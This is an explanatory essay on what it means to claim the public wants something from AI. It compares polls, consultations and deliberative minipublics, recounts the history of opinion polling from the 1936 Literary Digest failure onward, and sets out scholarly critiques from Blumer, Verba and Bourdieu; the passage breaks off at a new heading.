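# Who Gets to Declare What the Public Wants from AI

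## What it means to claim that the public wants something

Public opinion is what the members of a political community think about a public question. Scholars disagree about whether it is a sum of private answers or something that forms only when people discuss a question together. Nearly everyone in the argument over artificial intelligence still appeals to it. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the share of Americans who want more regulation at 66%. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, put it at 80% in an interview published as *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'* (Gioino, 2026). Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the AI model Claude, published a large survey with a section on what Americans want from AI governance.

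Each of these figures comes from asking people in a particular way. A poll asks a sample of people the same questions and counts their answers. A consultation is open to anyone who chooses to submit their views. A minipublic is a group chosen by lottery to resemble the population, whose members learn about an issue and then discuss it.

People who run these exercises often hope to gain legitimacy. A decision process is legitimate when it gives people reason to accept its results even if they disagree with them. According to *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025), rules for AI that ignore what people think risk losing legitimacy.

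### Three meanings of "the public wants"

In its plainest sense, the claim that the public wants something means that most people say they want it when asked. In September 2026 the AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent called it too fast. The center used a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection, so it could calculate a margin of error, which was plus or minus 2.9 percentage points. The figure is a solid estimate of how American adults would have answered that question that week.

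A majority in a poll doesn't show how much thought went into the answers. *Three Schools of Thought on "Public Opinion"* discusses the pollster Daniel Yankelovich's distinction between people's offhand "mass opinion" and their considered "public judgment", and his complaint that most media polls ignore it. A majority also doesn't show how much people care. In a survey of 1,502 registered voters for Who Decides, a nonprofit Bores launched in September 2026, respondents agreed across party lines that the public, and not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide AI's future. They also ranked AI last of 13 issues, as Gold (2026) noted in *The public wants a say in AI development*.

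Someone may instead mean that most people *would* say X once they had learned about the subject and discussed it. *Considered Opinions*, a study of deliberative polling in Britain, distinguishes this from what an ordinary poll measures. An ordinary poll is meant to show what the public does think, however little that may be, while a deliberative poll is meant to show what it would think with more information and effort. In a deliberative poll, the members of a minipublic answer the same questionnaire before and after discussion. James Fishkin, the political scientist who introduced the method, explains the need for it in *Strategies of Public Consultation* (2006). One person's opinion among millions changes nothing, so most people sensibly don't spend their time studying policy, and ordinary polls record the uninformed opinions that result.

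Discussion can produce a different sort of answer. In November 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, ran a deliberative poll with 503 people in the United States and India on AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. They were more open to the risky uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action, a condition that a yes-or-no question would probably not have revealed.

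The weakness of a claim based on a deliberative poll is that it describes a public that doesn't exist. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, call the argument for such polls "fundamentally counterfactual" for this reason. After five hundred people have thought about AI agents for some hours, everyone else still holds whatever view they held before. A government that acts on the participants' considered view may find that most voters hold a different one.

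When politicians and reporters say the public wants X, they often mean that organised groups are pressing for it. In *Reading Public Opinion*, Herbst studied how legislative staffers, activists and journalists judge public opinion. Herbst found that many of them dismissed the voice of the people as uninformed and nebulous, and relied on interest groups and the media instead. An interest group is easier to consult because it has a stated position and someone to call.

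AI has many such groups. Leading the Future, a political fund with money from OpenAI's president and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $7.6 million against Bores when he ran for Congress in 2026. Public First Action, which had $20 million from Anthropic, spent money supporting him, but he lost. Such pressure carries some information, since people who organise usually care more than people who answer a poll. But, as Fishkin warns, people who lack strong feelings or an organisation don't take part, and an interest group is then mistaken for the whole public.

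What organised groups obtain can differ for decades from what people say they want. Gioino compares AI with gun law, where 56% to 58% of Americans want stricter rules and close to 90% in both parties support measures like background checks, yet Congress rarely acts.

Asking what would prove a claim wrong can show which meaning the speaker has in mind. Another poll can test Bores's 80%. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. That question differs a little from his claim, but together with Navigator's 66% it suggests that he was right about a majority but put it too high. Testing a claim about considered opinion takes another round of deliberation, ideally with different briefing materials, and few people will pay for one. A claim about organised pressure, such as "people are demanding this", is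 almost unfalsifiable, because some group can be found on almost any side of almost any AI question.

### Value choices and regulation

Speakers also use the phrase about two kinds of decision. One is how AI models should behave, which is a choice between values. For example, a user might ask a chatbot for a persuasive essay in favour of a political position that many people find offensive, and someone has to decide whether the chatbot should write it. In the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says that a model should generally fulfil requests from anywhere on the opinion spectrum. In *Collective alignment* (2025), its account of asking about 1,000 people to judge such cases, OpenAI concedes that readers could interpret that line in many ways.

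The other kind of decision is about what the law should require. Colorado's Consumer AI Act deals with algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people. A legislature has to decide, for instance, what a company owes a person when it uses such an algorithm in hiring or housing. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes how the lab put the Act's proposals to 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado in October 2025, and compared their answers with those of control groups of 273 and 67.

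The difference matters because "the public" refers to different people in each case. Colorado's law binds people in Colorado, who elect the legislators who write it, while OpenAI's defaults reach users all over the world, who elect nobody at OpenAI. OpenAI can also let users customise a model, or in future offer several sets of defaults, whereas a legislature usually has to set one rule for everybody. So a majority counts for more in the legal case, because the losing side has to follow the same law.

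Some findings could support either a product change or a law. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, a summary by one of the six companies that took part, reports that forum participants wanted to know when they were dealing with an AI agent. A company could disclose this voluntarily, or a legislature could require it. The finding alone doesn't show which the participants would have preferred.

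### The steps between a question and a result

Every method of finding out what the public wants goes through the same steps. Someone pays for it, and someone selects the participants and frames the question. The organiser may give participants information, then collects their answers and combines them. Someone interprets the result, and a decision-maker uses it or ignores it. At each step, a different choice could have led to a different conclusion about what the public wants.

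The sponsor, whoever pays for the exercise, usually decides what it is about. That gives sponsors a lot of power on a new issue like AI, where, as Bores told Gioino, "even the questions that are being asked are up for grabs." Sponsors and pollsters often also have a use for the answer. Navigator Research, for example, publishes guidance on political messages alongside its polls. That is a reason to check its finding against a second source, and in this case Annenberg's 65% is consistent with it.

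Anthropic has selected people to ask about their hopes and fears for AI in two ways. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer talked with people who used Claude. To survey the general public, the company used the polling firm YouGov, whose online panel supplied 51,993 Americans, including people who never use AI. Among those non-users, 70% worried about job loss, compared with 54% of people who used AI at work every day. A survey limited to users would have missed the more worried group.

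Letting people select themselves is even riskier. When *Time* magazine invited the world to vote for the person of the century, Turks organised and sent in millions of votes. Fishkin reports that Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, came first in every category, including greatest entertainer.

The way a poll frames its question may affect how many people appear to want AI slowed down. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five American polls, in which 55% to 77% of respondents said AI was going too fast or should slow down. The lowest and highest figures come from polls taken within days of each other. CBS News and YouGov asked whether AI companies should stop, slow down, keep their current pace or speed up, and 55% chose stop or slow down. Quinnipiac University offered similar choices but added "until their safety can be evaluated" to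 the first two, and 77% chose one of those. Different samples may explain part of the 22-point gap, but it is far larger than the margins of error allow.

**Informing.** Most polls give respondents little or no information about the issue. A minipublic gets briefing materials, and whoever writes them can steer the outcome without saying anything false. Fishkin's example is the advertising for "clean coal", which compared it truthfully with dirty coal but left out natural gas and renewables. Stanford's lab tries to guard against this by having outsiders check its materials. For the forum on AI agents, academics and civil society groups vetted them for balance and accuracy.

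**Combining.** Anthropic's most quoted finding about fears, that 64% of Americans worry about AI taking jobs, counts everyone who chose "somewhat worried" or higher on a five-point scale. That cutoff is defensible, and Anthropic discloses it, but a stricter one would have given a smaller number. OpenAI asked participants to rank four possible answers to a prompt, had an AI model rank the same four according to the Model Spec, and compared the rankings. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that another model might interpret the Spec differently, which would affect the figure.

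**Interpreting.** Participants in the forum on AI agents were cautious about medical and financial uses but open to them under safeguards. A campaigner could accurately quote the caution, and a company could accurately quote the openness. In OpenAI's exercise, researchers and AI models turned the participants' rankings into proposed changes to the Spec, and nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals were what they had meant.

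OpenAI then adopted some changes, deferred others and set aside the rest on grounds of "principle or feasibility." One argument for this discretion is that participants had judged single conversations, without having to consider whether a permissive rule might let someone manipulate people on a mass scale. But it also let the company that had chosen the prompts decide which answers to act on.

### Five questions to ask of any exercise

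Revel and Pénigaud argue that nobody can check a result against what the public really wants, because no collective will exists apart from the procedures people use to look for it. Some pollsters, whose school *Three Schools of Thought* calls "Realism", hold that a poll can measure public opinion in an absolute sense if the pollster does it correctly. The two views have much the same practical consequence, because deciding whether a poll was done correctly means judging its procedure.

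Fishkin starts from two questions, who takes part and what kind of opinion they give. The steps above suggest three more.

1. **Who is included?** The answer should name the people left out as well. The Collective Intelligence Project, or CIP, a nonprofit that surveys people around the world about AI, cautions that its sample of 1,103 people in 69 countries is "not a nationally representative opinion poll." Such warnings tend to drop off when other people quote the percentages.

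2. **Who sets the question?** This covers the topic, the wording and the list of permitted answers. Anthropic's respondents picked their top hopes from a list of 17, so a hope that the company hadn't thought of could not win.

3. **How informed are the answers?** An offhand answer is perfectly good evidence of what people feel now. It is weaker evidence of what they would accept after hearing the costs.

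4. **Can outsiders check the work?** AP-NORC publishes its questions in full, which is how Hendrix could spot that one of them offered the option of AI developing at about "the right place", apparently a slip for "pace". OpenAI released its participants' responses as a public dataset. Outsiders can recount those, though they can't see how the internal review weighed them.

5. **Must anyone respond?** Usually nobody must. In 2023 CIP asked 1,000 Americans to rank statements about making AI safe, and OpenAI agreed beforehand to be what CIP's *AI Risk Prioritization* calls a "committed audience": it would consider the findings and reply to them. That is more than most polls get, and it still left OpenAI free to reply with a no.

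## How opinion polls gained authority in policy

American newspapers had run straw votes, informal counts of whoever cared to reply, since 1824. By the 1930s the *Literary Digest*, a weekly magazine, ran the biggest one and had correctly predicted the winner of five presidential elections in a row. The poll was also good business, because every ballot the magazine mailed carried a subscription form.

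In 1936 the *Literary Digest* mailed about 10 million ballots for its presidential poll, taking most of the names from telephone directories and car registrations. About 2.4 million came back. The magazine's final count, published as *Landon, 1,293,669; Roosevelt, 972,897* (1936), put the Republican Alf Landon well ahead of President Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt won 62.5% of the two-party vote, 19.6 points more than the 42.9% he had received in the poll.

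The editors took pride in printing figures that were "neither weighted, adjusted, nor interpreted." But in 1932 they had noticed that too few Democrats in Massachusetts and Rhode Island were returning their ballots, so they overrode their own count and correctly expected Roosevelt to carry both states. In 1936 they thought the figures for the same two states leaned too far towards Landon, but they still showed him winning both.

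George Gallup, the research director of an advertising agency, had started a syndicated newspaper poll the year before. According to *Mr. Dooley and Mr. Gallup* (Cushman, 2002), he promised his client newspapers their money back if his forecast was not more accurate than the *Digest*'s. Gallup used a quota sample. His office worked out how many men and women, farmers and city people, rich and poor the sample should contain, and sent interviewers to fill those numbers. The interviewers chose whom to question within each group, so one told to find six people on relief could pick any six.

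Gallup correctly forecast a Roosevelt victory but underestimated Roosevelt's share by more than 6 points, as Time's *Polls on Trial* recalled at the next election. A rival pollster, Elmo Roper, came within 2 points with 4,500 interviews. Picking the winner was still enough to make Gallup famous. Cushman repeats a story that Gallup predicted the *Digest*'s mistake in a July 1936 column, but HuffPost's *Dr. George Gallup and the Literary Digest Poll* quotes a statistical consultant, Dominic Lusinchi, who calls it a myth.

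### Why a small sample can beat a huge one

*Are Opinion Polls Useful?*, a 1946 American Historical Association pamphlet for soldiers, compares the pollster to a cook tasting soup. One spoonful is enough to judge the whole kettle if the cook has stirred it, but a bigger spoon doesn't help much if the cook hasn't.

The arithmetic behind this is short. Suppose a share *p* of the population holds some view, and a pollster draws *n* people at random. Repeated draws would give slightly different answers, scattered around *p* with a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). About 95% of draws land within 1.96 standard deviations of the truth, which gives the usual margin of error:

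**margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)**

The margin is widest when opinion splits evenly, so pollsters usually set *p* at 0.5. With *n* = 1,000, the square root comes to 0.0158 and the margin to 0.031, or about 3 percentage points. With 2,000 people, the margin is 2.2 points, the same figure Gallup gave his readers. Because *n* is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many interviews. The formula doesn't include population size, so a sample of 1,000 is about as precise for the United States as for Ohio.

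For the *Digest*'s 2.4 million replies, the formula gives a margin of error of 0.06 points. The actual error was about 300 times larger. The formula assumes that chance alone decided who ended up in the sample, but recipients of the *Digest*'s poll chose whether to reply, and Landon's supporters were more eager to do so.

In *"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, Lusinchi (2012) estimated how much nonresponse affected the result, using a May 1937 Gallup survey that asked people whether they had received a *Digest* ballot and returned it. For every 1,000 people on the magazine's mailing list, he estimated that 566 favoured Roosevelt and 434 favoured Landon. About 18% of the Roosevelt supporters returned their ballots, or 102 people, compared with a little over 31% of the Landon supporters, or 136 people. Roosevelt therefore got only 43% of the replies, even though most people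 on the list favoured him. Mailing 20 million ballots would have produced the same wrong result and made it look even more precise.

Lusinchi found that 54% of people with telephones and cars voted for Roosevelt. This contradicts the explanation, which Gallup promoted for decades and many textbooks still give, that the *Digest* failed because these people were rich and Republican. Lusinchi attributes 5.9 points of the error to the mailing list and 13.7 to non-response. The split is uncertain because he had to reweight the survey answers heavily. In the 1937 survey, 64% of the people who remembered getting a ballot claimed to have returned it, when the true rate was 24%. Using the same survey, the political scientist Peverill Squire had earlier attributed 11 points to the list and 7 to non-response. Both agree that the *Digest* would have named the right winner if everyone had replied.

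Gallup's own error in 1936 was also too large to be due to chance. DePaul University's *Forecasting the 1936 Presidential Election* puts his sample at 50,000, for which the margin-of-error formula gives 0.4 points, and he was off by more than 6. Strictly, the formula didn't apply to his polls, because his interviewers chose whom to approach and nobody could say what chance any given person had of being picked. That chance is also unknown for opt-in panels, the pools of volunteers that many online pollsters use today.

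Even a random sample can give biased results if many of the people selected refuse to take part. Bowman reports in *Knowing the Public Mind* that American industry studies found refusal rates for telephone polls of 38% to 46% in the 1980s and 58% by the mid-1990s. But a high refusal rate biases a poll only if the people who refuse think differently from those who take part. In 1997 the Pew Research Center compared an ordinary five-day poll with an eight-week one that included intensive efforts to persuade reluctant people, and found statistically significant differences on 5 of 85 questions. Chance alone would produce about four at the usual 5% threshold.

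Pollsters try to repair such gaps by weighting, which means counting the answers of under-represented groups more heavily. This makes the results somewhat less precise, which is probably why the AP-NORC poll on the pace of AI had a margin of error of 2.9 points, when the simple formula gives 2.1 for a sample of its size.

### The case for polling between elections

Gallup saw election forecasts as a way to test his methods. The first question he released, in October 1935, was about policy. He asked whether the government was spending too little, too much or about the right amount on relief and recovery. According to Hawbaker's *Taking 'the pulse of democracy'*, sixty percent said too much, and about forty newspapers carried the result. In 1940, when Gallup had an estimated 8 million readers, he and Saul Rae published *The Pulse of Democracy*, a book defending polling.

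The case for polls started from a weakness of elections that James Bryce, a British observer of American politics, had described in 1888. Voters choose a person who holds views on dozens of questions, so the result doesn't show which of those views they endorsed. Gallup's favourite example was Roosevelt's plan to add justices to the Supreme Court, which the public opposed soon after re-electing him by a landslide. Seats in Congress are no better a guide to public opinion. Cushman notes that after the 1936 election the Senate was nearly 5 to 1 Democratic, although the electorate had voted Democratic by only 3 to 2.

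Politicians had to guess at public opinion between elections. The American Historical Association complained that spokesmen announced what "labor feels" or what "the farmers demand," sometimes with no evidence. Gallup and Rae called the groups behind such claims minorities posing as the majority. A poll would let a legislator check the claims. Bryce had hoped for a day when the will of the majority could be known at all times, and Gallup believed that sampling had made this possible.

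The argument about elections is hard to fault, but it is less clear that a poll can fill the gap, and critics said so at once. Kreitner (2024), in *Lessons From the Birth of Modern Opinion Polling*, describes a 1940 article in *The Nation* in which the journalist James Wechsler summarised the conservative complaint that polls merely added up popular ignorance. Wechsler had watched fifty of Gallup's interviews and disagreed. He wrote that many answers came from half-knowledge, but others showed real insight from people whom nobody had asked for an opinion before.

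The American Historical Association argued that Congress shouldn't simply obey polls, because they had found that a third of the country had only a vague idea of what a tariff was. But Congress could still use them, as one kind of evidence among several, to learn how strongly people felt and how much they knew. The sociologists Herbert Blumer and Pierre Bourdieu later made a deeper objection, that a tally of separate answers is not public opinion.

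### Who paid for the polls, and who counted as the public

Gallup and Roper both came from market research, and their corporate clients in effect subsidised their polls on policy, which didn't pay for themselves. *A Gold Mine and a Tool for Democracy* (Igo, 2006) shows this from Roper's letters and other records. Gallup's 1,000 part-time interviewers cost $1,600 a week in 1940, and a member of his staff said that only market research money kept the poll going.

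This arrangement indirectly affected whom pollsters sampled. Companies that bought surveys about soap or films couldn't check the results, so they judged pollsters by their election forecasts. Pollsters therefore put their money and their largest samples into election polls. Forecasting an election requires the views of people who will vote, so Gallup designed his samples to match the voters he expected.

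In 21 of Gallup's surveys from 1936 and 1937, women made up 34% of respondents and African Americans 1.9%, though African Americans were about 10% of the population. Southern states kept most Black citizens from voting, and Gallup then left them out of his polls on political questions as well. Leaving them out was sensible for predicting who would win elections, but it is very hard to reconcile with his claim that polls let the whole people speak.

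Commercial pressure can't be the full explanation, because Roper had the same kind of clients, yet his surveys for *Fortune* magazine normally covered all adults, including Black Southerners, whom he left out only when estimating votes. The pollsters' own prejudices also played a part. Roper told his radio audience that women took less interest in affairs of state than in what Mrs. Jones had worn to tea.

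Sponsors probably had a more direct effect on the questions. Gallup's early polls rarely dealt with race, and Igo thinks this was probably because many of his client newspapers were in the South. The psychologist Arthur Kornhauser examined 155 questions about organised labour that seven polling organisations asked between 1940 and 1945. He judged that 4 favoured labour and 80 to 90 were slanted against it. Other survey researchers published replies to Kornhauser, and judging slant is partly subjective, but the ratio is about 20 to 1, so the imbalance would remain even if he misjudged many of the questions.

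### The 1944 inquiry and the 1948 failure

By 1944 it was Democrats who accused Gallup of manipulating his figures. That December a House committee investigating campaign spending examined the data of one of the major polls. Its chairman opened the hearings by remarking that Congress could be the first to benefit from polls. The committee's technical advisers found a number of defects, but they gave the method something close to an official endorsement by concluding that scientific sampling was "an important contribution to the needs of a well-informed democratic society," in words the American Historical Association reprinted.

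In 1948 every major pollster predicted that Thomas Dewey would beat President Harry Truman, and Truman won. The pollsters had assumed that workers, Black citizens and poorer women would vote at their usual low rates, but more of them voted. Disney cancelled its contract with Gallup. Eight days after the election, the Social Science Research Council, an academic body, appointed a committee to investigate. Its 391-page report identified eight steps in forecasting where errors could enter. The committee saw no reason to think that such large errors were unlikely to recur.

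Statisticians had criticised quota samples before 1948 with little effect, but pollsters then began to try probability sampling. In New York, Roper's staff had to call at every nth home on selected blocks. One of them, Elizabeth Wagner, reported locked front doors, hostile doormen and buildings in Harlem with no doorbells to count. When nobody answered at the assigned door, she wrote, interviewers could hear people at home on either side and could hardly be blamed for knocking there instead. Roper concluded that strict rules would turn honest interviewers into cheats, and he dismissed the method as a passing fashion among theoreticians.

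He was wrong about that, and probability sampling became the standard for careful American polls. But the problem he described was real, since the rule protects a sample only as far as interviewers follow it and the people selected agree to answer.

The failure did little lasting damage to the business. Within six months, polling and market research firms were as busy as before, and Roper reported that he hadn't lost a client. But the failure forced a reform that academic criticism had not, because millions of people could see that the forecast was wrong. Elections don't test polls on policy, and Igo notes that pollsters gave these polls smaller samples and fewer checks for that reason. Navigator's figure of 66% support for more AI regulation can't be checked against an election result either.

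### Polls inside the White House

Gallup had imagined polls as a way for citizens to instruct their government, but according to Igo, Franklin Roosevelt used them less to learn what the public wanted than to win support for things he had already decided to do. Roosevelt received secret reports from Hadley Cantril, a Princeton psychologist who worked for him unpaid. Cantril and his colleague Gerard Lambert, who had made his name advertising Listerine, included advice in the reports on how an unhelpful attitude "might be corrected."

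Every president from Franklin Roosevelt to the end of the twentieth century except Truman polled privately. Eisinger argues in *The Evolution of Presidential Polling* (2003) that they did so because they distrusted the older channels of public opinion, which were Congress, the parties and the press. Congress saw the polling as a threat, and in 1957 a House committee discovered that the State Department had been commissioning polls in secret. One official told the inquiry that what members of Congress heard from their constituents was merely "congressional opinion." The committee declared the department's polling illegal, but presidents continued to poll, and their parties paid for it.

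Richard Nixon built the most elaborate presidential polling operation up to that time. His pollsters asked about the Vietnam War, about whether the FBI director J. Edgar Hoover should retire and eventually about whether Nixon was responsible for the Watergate break-in. Nixon read some of the results and criticised the wording of questions. His chief of staff, H.R. Haldeman, controlled who saw the results. When another aide, Charles Colson, asked for a 1971 poll on veterans, Haldeman replied that the president had ordered that no one should see it. The White House also removed questions and answers from reports sent to the chairman of the Republican National Committee, whose organisation helped to pay for the polling.

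The secrecy was selective, because local polls that showed support for Nixon's policies were useful for persuading legislators. Haldeman recorded the president's annoyance when favourable figures hadn't reached a group of senators in time for a meeting. Any private sponsor can commission several polls and release only the flattering ones. The published figures may be accurate and still mislead, since nobody outside knows what else the sponsor asked.

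After Nixon, polling became part of the ordinary work of governing. In 1976, Jimmy Carter's pollster, Patrick Caddell, advised him that campaigning and governing could not be separated. Public polling also grew. Bowman counts 16 poll questions about Medicare in 1965, the year Congress passed it, and more than 1,400 about Bill Clinton's health plan in 1994, when the plan failed.

### Does policy follow opinion?

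Politicians plainly pay attention to polls, but it is much harder to show that public opinion changes policy. The American Historical Association listed measures that majorities had supported before Congress acted, including conscription and lend-lease aid to the Allies, but noted that Congress may have been considering them all along.

In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), the political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro tested whether policy follows public opinion. They collected questions that American pollsters had asked repeatedly in the same words between 1935 and 1979, and found 357 cases in which opinion had shifted significantly. Policy moved in the same direction as opinion in 43% of these cases, moved in the opposite direction in 22%, and didn't change in about a third. When policy did change, it therefore moved with opinion about two-thirds of the time, compared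 with the half expected by chance. The proportion was higher for large shifts on prominent issues.

Page and Shapiro judged from the timing that opinion influenced policy more often than the reverse, but they were careful to claim no more than that. A third factor, such as a war or a presidential campaign, can move both opinion and policy, even when one changes before the other. Roosevelt's and Nixon's use of polls makes this a practical concern. If a president persuades the public before signing a bill, policy will appear to have followed opinion even though the president drove both.

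In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page asked whose opinions influence policy. They studied 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002, and recorded whether the government adopted each within four years. For each proposal, they estimated support among people at the middle and at the 90th percentile of the income distribution, and scored the positions of 43 powerful interest groups.

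Taken alone, the views of middle-income Americans predicted policy fairly well. But their effect fell almost to nothing (a coefficient of 0.03) when Gilens and Page put them into one statistical model with the views of affluent Americans and the positions of interest groups, which had coefficients of 0.76 and 0.56. The status quo also had a strong advantage. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only 43% of the time.

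Newspapers reported this as proof that America was an oligarchy. But middle-income and affluent Americans mostly want the same things. Their preferences had a correlation of 0.78, which makes it hard to separate the two groups' influence in any model. Omar Bashir, in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015), ran simulations suggesting that the method tended to greatly underestimate the influence of middle-income Americans. He also noted that the model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes.

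Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien took a simpler approach to the same data in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017). They found that majorities of the rich and the middle-income group disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. On those, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle-income group 47%. This is strong evidence that the rich don't always win, but weaker evidence that the two groups have equal influence. Counting majorities treats a 51–49 disagreement the same as a lopsided one, and because most proposals fail, whichever group opposes a change is more likely to get its way.

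Peter Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) that middle-income people do well even where they and the affluent differ, because both groups usually like the same proposals best. A government that listened only to the affluent would still give most people much of what they want. Gilens answered that "democracy by coincidence" isn't enough, because it fails people when their interests differ from those of the affluent.

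Gilens has the stronger argument if the question is who holds power, and Enns does if it is whether people live under policies they like. Neither argument covers proposals that no pollster asked about. Gallup's early newspaper clients kept race out of his polls, so those polls contain very little evidence of what Americans wanted done about it.

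## Objections to treating polls as the public's voice, and the replies

In December 1947, the sociologist Herbert Blumer told a meeting of his colleagues that pollsters had worked hard on their technique without asking whether it measured public opinion. He argued that even if every answer they collected was valid, the total would represent something other than public opinion. The paper appeared in 1948 and is reprinted in *Symbolic Interactionism* (Blumer, 1969).

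### Counting people equally

Pollsters tended to think of the public as a collection of individuals. The social psychologist Floyd Allport had defended that view in *Toward a Science of Public Opinion*. He called the "voice of public opinion" a metaphor and wrote that a scientist describing what lies behind it would find only groupings of specific people.

Blumer started instead with the official who has to make a decision. A member of Congress considering a farm bill hears from farmers' organisations, unions and trade associations through letters, petitions, lobbyists and personal visits. Some of these groups are far more powerful than others, and their leaders speak for members who may be indifferent or even disagree. The member of Congress has to judge how much backing each view has, and considers only the views that seem to matter. Blumer argued that the public opinion that affects policy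 consists of the views that reach such officials, together with the backing each view has.

A poll doesn't record how much influence or commitment lies behind an opinion. The percentages don't show whether a respondent is an archbishop or an itinerant labourer, whether an organisation is pushing the same view, or whether the respondent will have forgotten it in a month. Blumer disputed the common view that polls had proved themselves by predicting elections. He pointed out that an election really is a count of separate individuals with equal weight, as is the market for toothpaste. Sampling suits both, but its success there doesn't show how pressure builds on a legislature.

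Theodore Newcomb, a social psychologist, replied in the same year. According to Arnold (2007), in *Tönnies’ Concept of Public Opinion and Its Utility for the Academic Field*, Newcomb held that pollsters did have a concept of public opinion, and that it was closer to the reality of the population than the theorists' ideals were. Arnold treats the clash as typical of a field that argues about definitions. That view is fair but limited, because agreeing on a definition would not settle how much attention a legislator should pay to a poll.

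In *The Citizen as Respondent* (Verba, 1996), the political scientist Sidney Verba accepted much of what Blumer had described and treated it as the reason to have polls. If officials ought to give equal consideration to everyone's needs, they have to know what those needs are. But they hear mostly from people who write letters, give money and join campaigns, and those people are better off and better educated than the rest. About 90% of Americans with advanced education and professional jobs said that they planned meetings and gave presentations, compared with about 5% of workers with a high school education and lower-status jobs. Answering a survey takes none of these skills, and the pollster chooses who takes part.

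Some people keep quiet because they don't care much, and Verba didn't think officials owed them equal attention. His example was abortion. In a large survey he ran with Kay Schlozman and Henry Brady, twice as many people took the most pro-choice position as the most pro-life one, and the pro-choice group was more educated. But abortion accounted for 58% of the pro-life group's political activity, compared with 11% of the pro-choice group's. Verba thought it reasonable for strongly held preferences to count for more. A poll should only remind officials that the activists don't represent everybody.

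Other people keep quiet because they lack money and skills. Families on AFDC, then the main cash welfare programme for poor parents, were more than twice as likely as Social Security recipients to report serious trouble meeting basic needs. Yet three times as many Social Security recipients as AFDC recipients had been politically active about their programme, and they were eight times as likely to belong to an organization concerned with it. An official who relied on letters and lobbyists would have concluded that welfare families were fairly content.

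Verba's survey also weakens Blumer's claim about what a sample can't show. It included questions about which organisations people belonged to, what political action they had taken and on which issue, and an ordinary poll could include them too. But a sample of a few thousand people will contain hardly any heads of trade associations, so it still misses the few individuals whose views carry the most weight with officials.

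Blumer had anticipated the argument from equality. He answered that it describes what public opinion ought to be, and so can't show that polls measure public opinion as it is. He was right, and Verba's case doesn't depend on denying it. They were closer on policy than their arguments suggest. Blumer allowed that a poll might serve as a "corrective supplement" to organised pressure, and Verba rejected government by survey. Verba wrote that without polls, weak leaders would still yield to pressure, which would come "more likely from the better parts of town."

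Gallup's *Six Reasons Polling Is Valuable in a Representative Democracy* makes the same defence. In it, Frank Newport, a scholar at the polling firm, notes that the average member of the House represents more than 700,000 people and can't learn their views from emails and town hall meetings. But a brief from the Scholars Strategy Network (2014) describes critics' worry that constant polling plays down the organised groups and social movements that push for change.

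Verba conceded that inequality can return through the sponsor, because polls cost money to run.

### Who chose the question, and who could answer it

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1973) built that concession into a much broader attack in *Public Opinion Does Not Exist*. He argued that pollsters who put one question to everybody and add up the answers assume that everyone can have an opinion, that all opinions have equal weight, and that people agree on which questions are worth asking. He had little interest in the usual complaints about unrepresentative samples.

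Bourdieu's best evidence concerns the choice of questions. He and his colleagues searched French polling institutes' files for questions about education and found more than 200 from the period after May 1968, when student protests and strikes shook the government, but fewer than 20 from earlier in the 1960s. Pollsters took up education once it had become a problem for people in power, and their questions reflected those people's concerns. They asked very often whether politics belonged in secondary schools but rarely whether schools should change the curriculum or teaching methods, although plenty of parents and pupils might have put those questions first.

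A pollster could fairly answer that polls should follow the news. But Verba granted Bourdieu's main point when he wrote that surveys let inarticulate people express their concerns only on issues the surveyor considers important. More sponsors with different interests would widen the range of questions. Asking people to name their own concerns would too, though someone must then sort thousands of answers into categories.

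To show that not everyone has an opinion, Bourdieu looked at people who didn't answer poll questions. Suppose a pollster asks whether people support the government, and 20% say yes, 50% say no and 30% don't reply. A newspaper can report those figures, or it can leave out the people who didn't reply and recalculate. Opposition then rises to 71% (50 of the remaining 70), even though nobody changed their answer.

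People who don't answer a poll question differ from those who do. Bourdieu found that women gave no reply more often than men, and that the gap widened as questions became more political. Less educated people were more likely to give no reply when a question required knowledge. On moral questions, such as whether parents should punish children, social classes differed little in how often they gave no reply. A percentage that leaves out the "no replies" therefore gives extra weight to educated men on the subjects that governments most want to know about.

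People who do answer may understand the question differently than the pollster intended. American sociologists had concluded from surveys that working-class people were authoritarian, but Bourdieu reported that this depended on the subject. People of higher social position were more likely to support sexual independence within marriage or a less repressive education, but less likely to support teachers who went on strike to protect their jobs. Workers would therefore look conservative in a survey that covered only family and morals, and radical in one that covered only strikes.

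This is a serious warning against relying on a single question, but it hardly shows that public opinion doesn't exist, since Bourdieu learned about the pattern from survey answers. He himself said polls could be useful to social science if researchers took precautions. For example, he wanted at least sixty questions to understand what people thought of one education minister's policies.

Bourdieu largely agreed with Blumer that opinions carry different weight. In his example, a minister of education responds to telephone calls and visits from deans, and would act differently if he followed a poll. Bourdieu also thought that polls describe opinion quite well when things are calm but fail in a crisis, when people have to choose between groups that have already taken sides. He suggested that interviewers drop their neutrality, tell respondents where unions, parties and other groups stood, and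 ask them to place themselves among those positions.

### Answers from people who had no view

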